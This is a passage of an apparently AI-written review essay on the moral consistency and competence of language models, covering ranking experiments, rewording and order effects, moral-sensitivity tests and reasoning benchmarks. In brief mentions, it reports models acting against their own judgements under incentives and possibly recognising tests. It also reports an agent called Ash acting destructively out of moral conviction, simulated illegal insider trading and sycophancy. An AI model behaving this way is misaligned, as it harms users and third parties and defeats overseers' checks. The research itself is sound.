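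On the 136 selected scenarios, OLMo-3 gave the wrongful option a probability 18 points higher when it acted than when it judged. However, it had reasoned before judging but not before acting. The gap fell to 8.4 points when the model also had to judge immediately, and to 5.5 points when the incentive was removed as well. In this model, then, the lack of time to reason accounts for roughly half of the original gap, the incentive for about 3 points, and the change from observer to actor for the rest. That remainder is consistent with role-play, though a second-person description might change the answers for other reasons.

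The possibility that the model recognised a test is the hardest explanation to check. Telling OLMo-3 that the prompts were part of an internal safety evaluation did not detectably change the incentive's effect, but this would also be the result if the model already treated every such scenario as a test. Researchers could compare agents' behaviour in tests with records of real use, or weaken the activation pattern associated with being tested. Xu and Sun's results suggest caution about the second method, because a vector labelled as test awareness might also change related dispositions. A convincing experiment would separately vary the character, the incentive and how realistic the situation seems, within the same scenarios.

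Reasoning about the stakes before acting seems to help, as it brought the choices of both Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3 closer to the models' own judgements. But when Reblitz-Richardson then tried scenarios in which following a written approval rule would harm an absent third party, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule. A care robot that behaved this way might wait for a manager's permission to call the doctor while a patient was in danger.

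An AI system can also do damage by acting on a moral conviction. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers ran AI agents with real email accounts and file access for two weeks. One agent, Ash, acted destructively after becoming convinced that this was morally justified. The paper attributes Ash's recklessness partly to unwarranted confidence in its own ethical objectivity.

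## Whether language models rank actions consistently

A model can act against its own judgement only if that judgement stays the same when somebody asks again. One way to check this is to have the model compare many pairs of actions and see whether its answers form a consistent ranking.

Wasson and colleagues ran this check on five models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing that people had already rated for severity, and sorted them into six blocks from most to least severe. Each block had one violation of each of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They had each model pick the morally worse violation in each of the 21 possible pairs within a block. They presented every pair in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of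 21 comparisons, and the five models together produced 60 sets.

Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2", the labels of the two situations, rather than sampling written answers. If "1" has a probability of 0.8, the model would output "1", marking the first situation as worse, 80% of the time.

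### Three tests for a ranking

Probabilities like these can fit a ranking in several ways, and Wasson and colleagues tested three:

- Weak utility model: the model has one order of the seven violations and follows it at least half the time on every pair.
- High certainty model: the model has one order and follows it at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- General random utility model: the model has several orders and draws one of them each time it answers.

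The third option may sound as if it allows anything, but it doesn't. Suppose x beats y in 90% of answers and y beats z in 90%. Then at least 80% of the orders drawn must put x above y and y above z, and all of those put x above z. So x has to beat z at least 80% of the time. For any three options, the rule is:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

With seven options there are further conditions, so the researchers had a program search for a mixture of the 5,040 possible orders that would reproduce a model's probabilities. These invented cases show how the three tests can disagree:

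| x over y | y over z | x over z | One order, half the time | One order, 90% of the time | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | No | No | Yes |

The majorities in the last row form a cycle, but a mixture of consistent rankings can still produce them, just as a group of nurses can when each nurse's ranking is consistent.

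The weak model fitted 36 of the 60 sets, the high certainty model fitted 8, and the mixture fitted 13. GPT-5.2 did best. The weak model fitted 10 of its 12 sets, and the high certainty model fitted 6.

These counts make the models look less consistent than they are. Each set contains 35 groups of three violations, and a cycle in any one of them fails the whole set. A model that decided every pair by coin toss would pass about once in 400 attempts. The paper's results table lists 39 cycles among 2,100 groups of three, or just under 2%, where coin tosses would produce 25%. The mixture test is very strict because the researchers read exact probabilities and allowed only for rounding error. A model with probabilities of 99%, 99% and 97% would fail it, since 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01, which is above the limit of 1.

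Some cycles, however, appeared regardless of the order in which the situations were presented. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both produced such a cycle among the same three violations: a boy telling a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, a staff member talking over the mayor's speech, and a former US general saying he would never buy an American product.

### Swapping the two situations

The effect of presentation order is more worrying than the cycles. Wasson and colleagues compared the results from the two orders for each model and block, and the ranking or the list of cycles changed in 26 of 30 comparisons.

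That count treats a swap of two neighbours in the ranking the same as a complete reversal. GPT-5.2's rankings stayed the same in three blocks, and in the other three only neighbours changed places. Other models' rankings changed much more. The fourth block includes a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team. People had rated the first 3.2 for wrongness on a five-point scale and the second 1.9. In one presentation order, Grok and Gemini ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven violations and the bake sale as the least bad. In the other order, both ranked the bake sale as worse than running over the squirrel.

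A tendency to choose the first situation in each pair could have this effect. If the prompts always show a before b, b before c and a before c, this tendency produces the transitive ranking a, b, c. Reversing every pair reverses the ranking. The layout of the prompts may partly explain the order in some of the 36 sets that passed the weak test, but it can't explain everything, because the models ranked the same violations differently.

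Newer evidence suggests that the effect of option order varies greatly between models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tests how easily models yield to users rather than how they rank actions, asked several models each question 33 times with the options in varying order. In 82.7% of cases, a model gave the same answer all 33 times. But for GPT-5-mini, changing the order shifted results by as much as 23 percentage points.

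### What averaging can hide

Researchers often average a model's answers over many prompts before they look for a ranking. This can create an order that none of the prompts produced. Suppose a model says which of two things the care robot might do is worse: hiding the man's pill in his porridge, nagging him, or calling his doctor. It answers in three sets of prompts, and the invented figures below show how often it calls the first action in each pair worse:

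| | Hiding v. nagging | Nagging v. calling | Hiding v. calling | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 20% | None (a cycle) |
| Set 2 | 90% | 20% | 90% | Hiding, calling, nagging |
| Set 3 | 20% | 90% | 90% | Nagging, hiding, calling |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 67% | Hiding, nagging, calling |

The averages give a ranking that passes the mixture test, although set 1 has no ranking and the other two sets have different ones. Averaging can therefore create this kind of order where it was missing, and when every set passes the test, their average always passes too.

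When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages, although it had failed in every individual set. Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings matched no individual set. Their table confirms this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking in the fourth block, in both presentation orders.

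An average over different blocks summarises a model's general leanings. The blocks describe different acts, so a model may reasonably treat a breach of loyalty as worse than cruelty in one block and less bad in another. But someone who asks the care robot about one patient gets the answer to one prompt. Knowing that the model usually puts physical care first doesn't tell them whether it will do so this time.

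### Rewording an agent's situation

Libert and colleagues tested consistency in a setting closer to real use. They put nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in charge of three simulated tasks:

- An agent at an industrial plant detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but waiting may let the chemicals spread.
- A support agent can recommend a dearer plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost.
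- An agent at a financial company can answer a customer's question about personal data or, as its employer prefers, send a link to the privacy policy.

The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario in different words and combined them with five levels of stakes, such as a bigger leak or a more expensive plan. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. For each scenario, they also ran 1,000 trials in which extra information resolved the dilemma, such as a manager's approval to shut off the leak, for a total of 3,500 trials per scenario and 10,500 per model.

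They scored four properties, each based on how often the agent took a particular action:

- Stability measures whether rewording matters. It is 1 if all five versions produce the same rate, and 0 if they split as evenly as possible between "never" and "always".
- Monotonicity measures whether the rate moves in one direction as the stakes rise. It divides the net change by the total movement. Rates of 10%, 30%, 20%, 40% and 50% have a net change of 40 points and a total movement of 60, which gives 0.67.
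- Decisiveness is the average of 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the rate at each level of stakes. A rate of 50% scores 0, 90% scores 0.64 and 100% scores 1.
- Pareto viability covers the trials in which everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it. It equals 2c − 1, where c is the share of these trials in which the agent chose that option, so tossing a coin scores 0.

The formulas for stability and monotonicity also correct for chance variation between runs. The overall score is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, so one bad score lowers it a lot. For example, three scores of 1 and one of 0.1 give 0.56.

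Averaged over the three scenarios, the overall scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model took the action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest difference was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always took the action in one version of a scenario and almost never did in another with the same stakes. This is the worst case out of many, but a company that deploys an agent with a single set of instructions doesn't know whether it has picked a bad one.

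Monotonicity was generally high, with only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scoring below 0.9. For example, as the price of the new plan rose, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of recommending it fell from 96% to 2%. However, a model whose recommendations don't change with the stakes also gets the top score, because its rate never reverses direction. Low decisiveness was more common. On the question about personal data, six models scored below 0.20, so they answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

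The overall score rewards firmness, even when it is unwise. Several smaller models scored very well on the chemical spill scenario by doing what the engineer on site wanted, whatever the stakes. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that training models to maximise the score might make them rigid, and warn that three scenarios are too few to rank models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the spill scenario and 0.21 on the personal data one, so a different choice of scenarios could easily have changed the ranking.

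Rewording does not always have such large effects. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) asked four models whom to save in a medical emergency, after the user had expressed a preference for saving the young or the old. The researchers phrased this preference in ten ways, changing details such as capital letters, filler words and synonyms. The difference between the two preferences' effects usually kept its direction across phrasings, and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern every time. These changes affected one sentence, whereas Libert and colleagues rewrote whole scenarios.

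Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, can also affect its choices. In the insider trading scenario that Libert's team also studied, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trades from 5.3% to 53.3%. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded illegally at any temperature or in any wording tested. They may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise the scenario, which had been public for some time.

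### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported an earlier and more optimistic result in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question ten times in each order and averaged the answers.

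They then fitted a score to each outcome. In their model, the value of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ², and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the same normal-distribution curve as in the Moral Machine voting system. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

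Larger models behaved more as if they had such scores. The scores predicted their choices more accurately, and the chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

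These were preferences rather than moral judgements, and consistent preferences can still be bad. For example, GPT-4o's scores implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Why the results differ

The two studies of rankings disagree less about cycles than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues report how often three outcomes form a cycle, while Wasson and colleagues report how often a whole set contains no cycles. If each of the 35 groups of three in a set had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, about 30% of sets would contain at least one (1 − 0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.30). In Wasson and colleagues' data, just under 2% of the groups formed cycles, and 40% of sets contained at least one.

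The studies' choice of items matters too. Most pairs drawn from a list that includes kayaks and asteroids are easy to rank. Wasson and colleagues compared violations of similar severity, where a small bias can more easily change the answer. Libert and colleagues built dilemmas in which both options were defensible.

The main disagreement is about how to interpret choices that depend on the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders because they think a model that always picks option A, whichever outcome it labels, is expressing indifference. GPT-4o picked A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also made the fitted scores much more accurate.

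That improvement doesn't show that the models were indifferent. Suppose a model has a mild preference for x, worth 0.5 on the logistic scale that preference models use, and a bias worth 1 towards whichever option comes first. When x comes first, the model picks it 82% of the time, because the preference and the bias add up to 1.5. When x comes second, the model picks it only 38% of the time. The model usually picks the first option in both cases, though it prefers x. The average is 60%, which reflects the preference, so averaging would improve the fit here too.

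Indifference would also not excuse some of the moral answers. If Grok and Gemini switched between the squirrel and the bake sale because they ranked neither as worse, the failure to rank them would itself be a mistake.

Libert and colleagues consider two explanations for the instability they found. A model may have an underlying policy that wording partly obscures, or it may only react to particular wordings. The evidence fits the first explanation better when the differences between actions are large, because models respond to rising stakes in a fairly orderly way and scores fitted to some of a model's choices predict others. Nobody has shown that models have a stable ranking in close cases, which are the ones people are most likely to ask for help with.

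### Are people more consistent?

Several experiments cited by Wasson and colleagues found that people's moral judgements also change with the order and wording of questions. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a forum post surveying the research on people, reaches no single conclusion about how reliable human judgements are.

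*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* by Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), whose design Wasson and colleagues followed, is the closest human comparison for transitivity. Everyone's choices fitted the mixture model, so Regenwetter and colleagues could describe each person as having uncertain but transitive preferences. Language models failed the mixture-model test more often than any other except the 90% test. A model in which each person follows one order with few errors fitted the human choices badly, and neither people nor language models were consistently decisive.

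However, this comparison favours people. Researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from a limited number of answers, and a statistical test allows for the uncertainty. A person whose true probabilities were 99%, 99% and 97% would almost certainly pass, while a language model with the same probabilities fails. A fair comparison would sample each model's answers as often as a person's, analyse both in the same way, and show people every pair in both orders.

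Answers can change with a morally relevant feature and still be consistent. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes an experiment in which people decided how many civilians should be sacrificed in a war. Each person judged 21 scenarios twice, once with everyone unwilling to take part and once with either the civilians or the soldiers willing. Because consent matters morally, the researchers expected people to sacrifice at least as many civilians when the civilians were willing as when they were not.

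### Training and reasoning

Training can reduce order effects without making a model much more independent of the user. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for its own moral arguments. On highly ambiguous moral choices, reversing the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% after. But the trained model accepted the user's framing of a situation slightly more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%. When the researchers described a conflict from each side in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story in 44% of cases, almost as often as before training.

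Reasoning before answering might help too, but Wasson and colleagues did not test this. They switched reasoning off in all five models because their method needs the probabilities for the first token a model writes. They also excluded Anthropic's Claude because it does not provide those probabilities. Libert and colleagues don't say whether their models reasoned first.

The closest evidence concerns economic choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) compared the choices of four small models (8 or 9 billion parameters) with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made their choices more deterministic but did not remove the position bias. In Llama 3.1, Ministral 3 and Gemma 2, the estimated bias grew from 0.2–0.7 to 1.5–2.6. In Qwen 3, it changed direction, from 0.3 to −1.1. Some of the growth may reflect the more deterministic choices. The largest reasoning models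 may also behave differently from these small ones.

Researchers could test whether a model ranks actions consistently by letting it reason and counting its final answers. Asking about each of Wasson and colleagues' 126 pairs 100 times in each order would require 25,200 answers per model, about two and a half times as many as Libert's team collected.

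## Whether the verdicts respond to moral reasons

A model can consistently rank actions by something morally irrelevant, such as the length of their descriptions. To demonstrate moral competence, it has to reach its verdicts because of features such as harm or consent, but a correct verdict alone doesn't show what caused it.

The contrast between competence and performance comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, where competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance is the use of that knowledge. When people perform well, we often attribute it to competence. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn that this inference is unsafe for language models, which may produce the right output without the understanding or concern that usually produces it in people. Few tests address the difference. In *Beyond Verdicts*,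 Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar find that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements.

### Three obstacles to testing

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence. They identified three obstacles.

One difficulty is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may only imitate moral reasoning. Training data includes the standard moral test questions and commentary on the answers, so a sensible reply to the trolley problem is little evidence of moral reasoning.

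Haas and colleagues call the next obstacle moral multidimensionality. A verdict depends on many considerations, and a competent judge has to separate the relevant ones from the rest. UAB Reporter (2026), in an interview with co-author Joshua May, gives the example of lying to your spouse, which is usually wrong but is fine if you are planning a surprise party. Whether it is Monday or Tuesday makes no difference. Models often respond to irrelevant details. Some have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to write a short reply or choose from a list. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that responses could change when they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

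The last obstacle is pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, so a good answer in one setting may be a bad one in another. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a joint global effort. Freire and colleagues describe the obstacle differently, as a model's tendency to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of a single stable one. A tester would study the first problem by comparing a model's answers with local norms, and the second by comparing its answers with each other.

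Haas and colleagues propose getting around the facsimile problem with adversarial tests, which are new questions designed so that imitation leads to the wrong answer. Their example involves artificial insemination that would make a child's father also its half-brother. *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford class notes by Moore and Gottlieb, gives two versions of a similar case. In both, an infertile man's father agrees to help the man and his wife have a child. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's knowledge and consent.

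The family relationships are the same in both versions. Most texts about a man fathering a child with his son's wife are probably about incest or betrayal, so a model that imitated them would condemn the sperm donation on those grounds. A competent model would notice that the donation involves no sex or deception. It might still object for a different reason, perhaps that the son could feel pressed to accept. Such questions also become less useful as tests once people discuss them online, because later models can learn the answers.

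A confirmatory test looks for evidence of competence by changing the details of a case and checking that the verdict changes only when it should. For the lying spouse, the verdict should stay the same if we move the lie from Monday to Tuesday, and change if we add the surprise party. A model could pass one test by luck, so the evidence comes from passing many with different details. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

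### Finding the features that matter

When the man refuses his pill, the robot has to recognise without being told that his autonomy is at stake. Its cameras also record the colour of his curtains and what is on television, and it has to pick out the refusal as what matters. Researchers call this ability moral sensitivity.

*Discerning What Matters* reports two experiments on this question. Kilov's team gave six language models and members of the public short descriptions of moral situations. They asked both groups to list the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each one mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Other people then saw pairs of answers, without being told who had written them, and chose the better answer on each of the five tasks. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

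The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published research and 590 judges. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. The second experiment used 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection and 586 judges, and professional philosophers also answered. GPT-4o had rewritten the scenarios to remove morally loaded words, and the relevant features were now mixed with irrelevant details.

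The table gives the scores for identifying relevant features as the share of comparisons that each model would win against the human answers. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
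| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Kilov's team call this a "striking reversal" and conclude that tidy vignettes make the task easier for the models. Their conclusion is plausible, but "striking" overstates the reversal. Only three of the six models fell below the human answers. None of the six differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion, and Gemini did better than people at noticing missing information.

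The human answers were also unusually good because the researchers chose the best of several for each vignette, while each model had only its first answer used. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive, and their failure in the second counts less against them.

The experiments don't show what caused the drop either. The new scenarios contained more irrelevant detail and less moral language, and they could not have been in the models' training data. Any of these differences might have lowered the scores. The judges also rated the philosophers' answers no higher than the public's. Philosophers may be no better at this task, or ordinary judges may not recognise when they are. All six models are now well behind the best available.

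### The same features, with distractions

Most of the same team reached a more optimistic conclusion in July 2026. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model lists the same relevant features after someone adds irrelevant material. The test doesn't use human answers, because they are expensive and survey participants increasingly write them with AI. It also doesn't use a language model as judge, because the judge would need the ability being tested.

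The researchers had GPT-5.4 write thousands of vignettes and selected 1,000, covering many combinations of moral concerns in settings from family life to public institutions. To add distractions, they put a short emotional or neutral story before the vignette, worked irrelevant details into it, or placed the vignette after an unrelated chat. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the relevant features with and without the distractions.

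To compare two lists, the researchers converted the features into vectors, matched each feature with the most similar one on the other list, and averaged the cosines. Lists for the same vignette with and without distractions averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated vignettes. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but Kilov and colleagues conclude that the moral content stayed much the same. The measure can detect failure, since a tiny older model scored close to the level for unrelated vignettes in several conditions.

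However, it can also miss a serious one. Suppose a model lists five features of the refused medicine, and a distraction then makes it omit the refusal. If the other four features match at 0.95 and the refusal's closest match scores only 0.60, the average is (4 × 0.95 + 0.60)/5 = 0.88, which is above every model's average in the study. The robot would pass even though it ignored the refusal, which should have stopped it.

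The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they measure different things. In the earlier one, people judged whether a list of features was good. The later one measures whether a list is stable, and a bad list can be stable. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gave the same generic answer to everything would score perfectly. They rely on earlier research to argue that models already do well on clean vignettes, so stability means they continue to do well.

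The vignettes differ too. In 2025 the researchers removed words that signalled a moral issue, but in 2026 they kept only vignettes with a high proportion of such words, gave priority to the clearest examples, and added distractions around them. A model could pass the later test by picking out the moral vocabulary. The later models are also much stronger, and the researchers had them reason at length. Testing those models on the 2025 vignettes would show how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the test.

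A model may also list a feature without using it to reach its verdict. The emotional stories came from an experiment by Shaw and colleagues. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports that, in this experiment, irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%. The two results are compatible, because a model may name the same considerations with or without a sad story and still reach a different verdict.

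### Grading the reasoning

Many dilemmas have more than one defensible answer, so a tester can learn more from how a model argues than from its verdict. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, grades the argument. In each of its 1,000 scenarios, a model either advises someone or has to act itself. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote roughly 23 criteria for each scenario, weighted from −3 to +3. In the care robot's case, an expert might give +3 for recognising that the man is competent and −3 for recommending that the robot hide the pill. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score rises for those with positive weights and falls for those with negative weights.

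Chiu and colleagues mostly graded the thinking traces, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. These are the average shares of criteria that 14 models from 2025 satisfied:

| What the criteria cover | Satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Clear, well-supported steps | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1% |
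| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% |

The paper's text gives 77.5% for avoiding harm and 41.5% for weighing considerations, but the averages above are calculated from its model-by-model results. Either way, models avoid bad advice more reliably than they explain why one consideration should outweigh another. But part of this gap comes from the scoring. An answer satisfies a negatively weighted criterion by not doing what the criterion describes, so an empty answer would satisfy all of those criteria.

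Low scores don't necessarily mean poor reasoning. To check the benchmark, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words on 30 of the scenarios. Experts arguing for one set of conclusions averaged 0.53, and those arguing for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. This is good evidence that the criteria don't favour one side. If 1 is the top score, it also suggests that a good answer by a human expert gets little more than half marks. Longer reasoning traces have more chances to meet a criterion, which may be why the largest model in a family was never the best before the researchers corrected for length.

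Zhu and Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the experts had an easier task than the models, because the experts listed everything a good answer should contain while the models had to write one. When they asked three leading models to list criteria instead, the lists covered 83.6–89.0% of what the experts had included. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After they had these rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same final answers.

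This shows that the original scores understated the models' knowledge. But the easier tests barely separate strong models from weak ones. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small 2024 model, wrote criteria that covered 81.2% of the experts' points. On the rewritten benchmark, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9. Either small models reason about morality almost as well as large ones, or the new criteria are so general that most fluent answers meet them. Some of the tested models also helped write the new benchmark. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini reviewed them.

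The facsimile problem is also severe when models list the considerations that usually arise in a kind of dilemma, since thousands of essays and advice columns contain such lists. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

### Does the written reasoning produce the verdict?

Grading a model's reasoning tells us about its verdict only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the verdict.

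Chiu and colleagues compared the scores of models' thinking traces with the scores of their final answers. The correlation was 0.21, or 0.47 after they corrected for length, though with so few models the 0.47 could be chance (p = 0.08). Even a perfect correlation would not establish faithfulness, because a thorough model could write good traces and good answers without using the traces to produce the answers. For closed models such as GPT-5, the researchers usually had access only to generated summaries of the traces.

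Samway and colleagues (2025) gave more than 50 models 640 variants of the trolley problem, in an experiment described in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and more to consequences when they explained it afterwards. If both kinds of text described how models decide, the timing probably wouldn't matter this much. Reasoning first may change how a model decides, in which case each text could be accurate about its own case. But a user who asks for an explanation after the verdict has little reason to assume that it describes what led to the verdict.

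Written reasoning affects verdicts. MINT Lab reports a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues in which asking a model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on a set of moral questions by 4%, while asking it to consider counterfactuals raised its accuracy by 9–16%. But the text could still influence the verdict through its tone or vocabulary rather than its argument.

A direct test would change only the argument. Suppose a model writes, "He is competent and the pill is only a vitamin, so the robot should accept his refusal." Researchers could change "vitamin" to "heart drug" and let the model continue. If the verdict never changed, the vitamin was probably not a reason for it. They could also add an irrelevant influence, such as a hint that the user wants the robot to call the doctor, and check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning when the verdict shifts.

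### Must a moral judge act for reasons?

Some philosophers would not be satisfied by any of these tests, because they think machines cannot act for reasons at all. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules for a computer to follow, much as McDowell held. The other applies even to a machine that always picks the right targets:

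1. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to see something as counting in favour of an action.
2. Machines have no such mental states.
3. So machines never act for reasons, and therefore never for the right reasons.
4. When someone kills, it matters morally that they do so for the right reasons.
5. So there is something wrong with letting machines kill, even if they choose the same targets as a good soldier.

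The fourth premise draws support from cases such as a soldier who obeys every law of war but enlisted because he enjoys killing. Many people would object to sending him into battle even if they knew he would never shoot a civilian.

The argument shows that machines can't tell right from wrong only if telling right from wrong requires acting for reasons, and this seems false. Someone reading a newspaper can judge correctly, and for good reasons, that a minister behaved badly, without doing anything about it. Freire and colleagues similarly distinguish moral competence, which concerns judgement, from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility.

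A critic could reply that judging for reasons requires beliefs, just as acting for reasons does. The argument then depends on the second premise, which functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, would reject as a general claim about machines. On their view, the robot believes that the man has refused if his refusal puts it in a state that combines with its other information and goals to stop it pressing him, and that ends if he changes his mind. If this state leads the robot to wait, then the refusal is its reason for waiting, whether the robot is made of neurons or silicon.

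People often cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett to support such claims. Dennett observed that the easiest way to predict a chess program is to treat it as wanting to protect its queen. Freire and colleagues reply that this strategy is useful but implies nothing about what the program is really like. That is a fair reply to anyone who infers beliefs from convenience alone, but functionalists also require that the internal state exist and play its role across many situations, including when the wording changes or an incentive favors acting differently.

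This makes the second premise partly empirical, and the experimental results so far are mixed. Changing a model's activations can change its moral verdicts, but the components involved often respond to any kind of good and bad, not only moral good and bad, and some models act against their own judgements. A functionalist could reasonably say that current models sometimes have something like moral reasons, though less stable ones than a person's.

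Critics may answer that the right functional role isn't enough. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) find it plausible that robots will lack capacities that people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. Empathy helps a nurse notice that a patient is frightened. But if a robot detected fear just as well and gave it the same weight, critics would have to explain why its lack of feeling for the patient made its judgement defective.

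A more practical reply is that reliably telling cases apart is enough for many purposes, even if the second premise is true. A sniffer dog knows nothing about the law on explosives, but airports use it because it tells dangerous bags from safe ones. A system that flagged doubtful refusals for a nurse to review could be worth having even if it had no reasons for anything. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that a useful robot in war would have to distinguish combatants from noncombatants, just as soldiers must. If it did so more accurately than soldiers, refusing to use it would lead to more civilian deaths.

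The case of the soldier who enjoys killing is less decisive than it looks. One reason not to send him is that we expect him to break the rules when nobody is watching, and that expectation is hard to set aside even if we are told he won't. He also differs from a machine that has no reasons, because he acts for bad ones. Such a machine is closer to a guided missile, and we judge the use of a missile by the reasons of the people who fire it.

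But anyone who appeals to a system's reliability needs evidence that it is reliable. An airport can test a sniffer dog on thousands of bags and open them to see whether it was right, but nobody can check a care robot's moral verdicts this way. So even someone who cares only about results has reason to care what the robot responds to.

Reasons also matter for their own sake in some decisions. If the robot overrides the man's refusal and calls his doctor, he can fairly ask why. The robot could answer him without having beliefs, by giving an accurate record of what led to the call. A plausible explanation composed afterwards would not be enough, even if calling the doctor was right.

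## Combining learned judgement with explicit reasoning

If the robot calls the doctor because of an explicit rule, it can show the man which rule it applied and which facts triggered it. Finding a good rule is hard. In hand-written systems, the programmer decides how much each duty counts. The Andersons tried to learn these weights from cases that ethicists had already judged.

### Learning rules from judged cases

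*MedEthEx* (Anderson et al.) describes an advisor for health workers based on Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics. It handles cases in which a patient has rejected a treatment and the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option is scored from −2 to 2 on how far it violates or satisfies three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harming the patient, and to promote the patient's welfare. Anderson et al. counted only 18 possible cases of this dilemma. The system learned a rule from four of them, and its answers to the other 14 matched what the researchers took to be the consensus among bioethicists.

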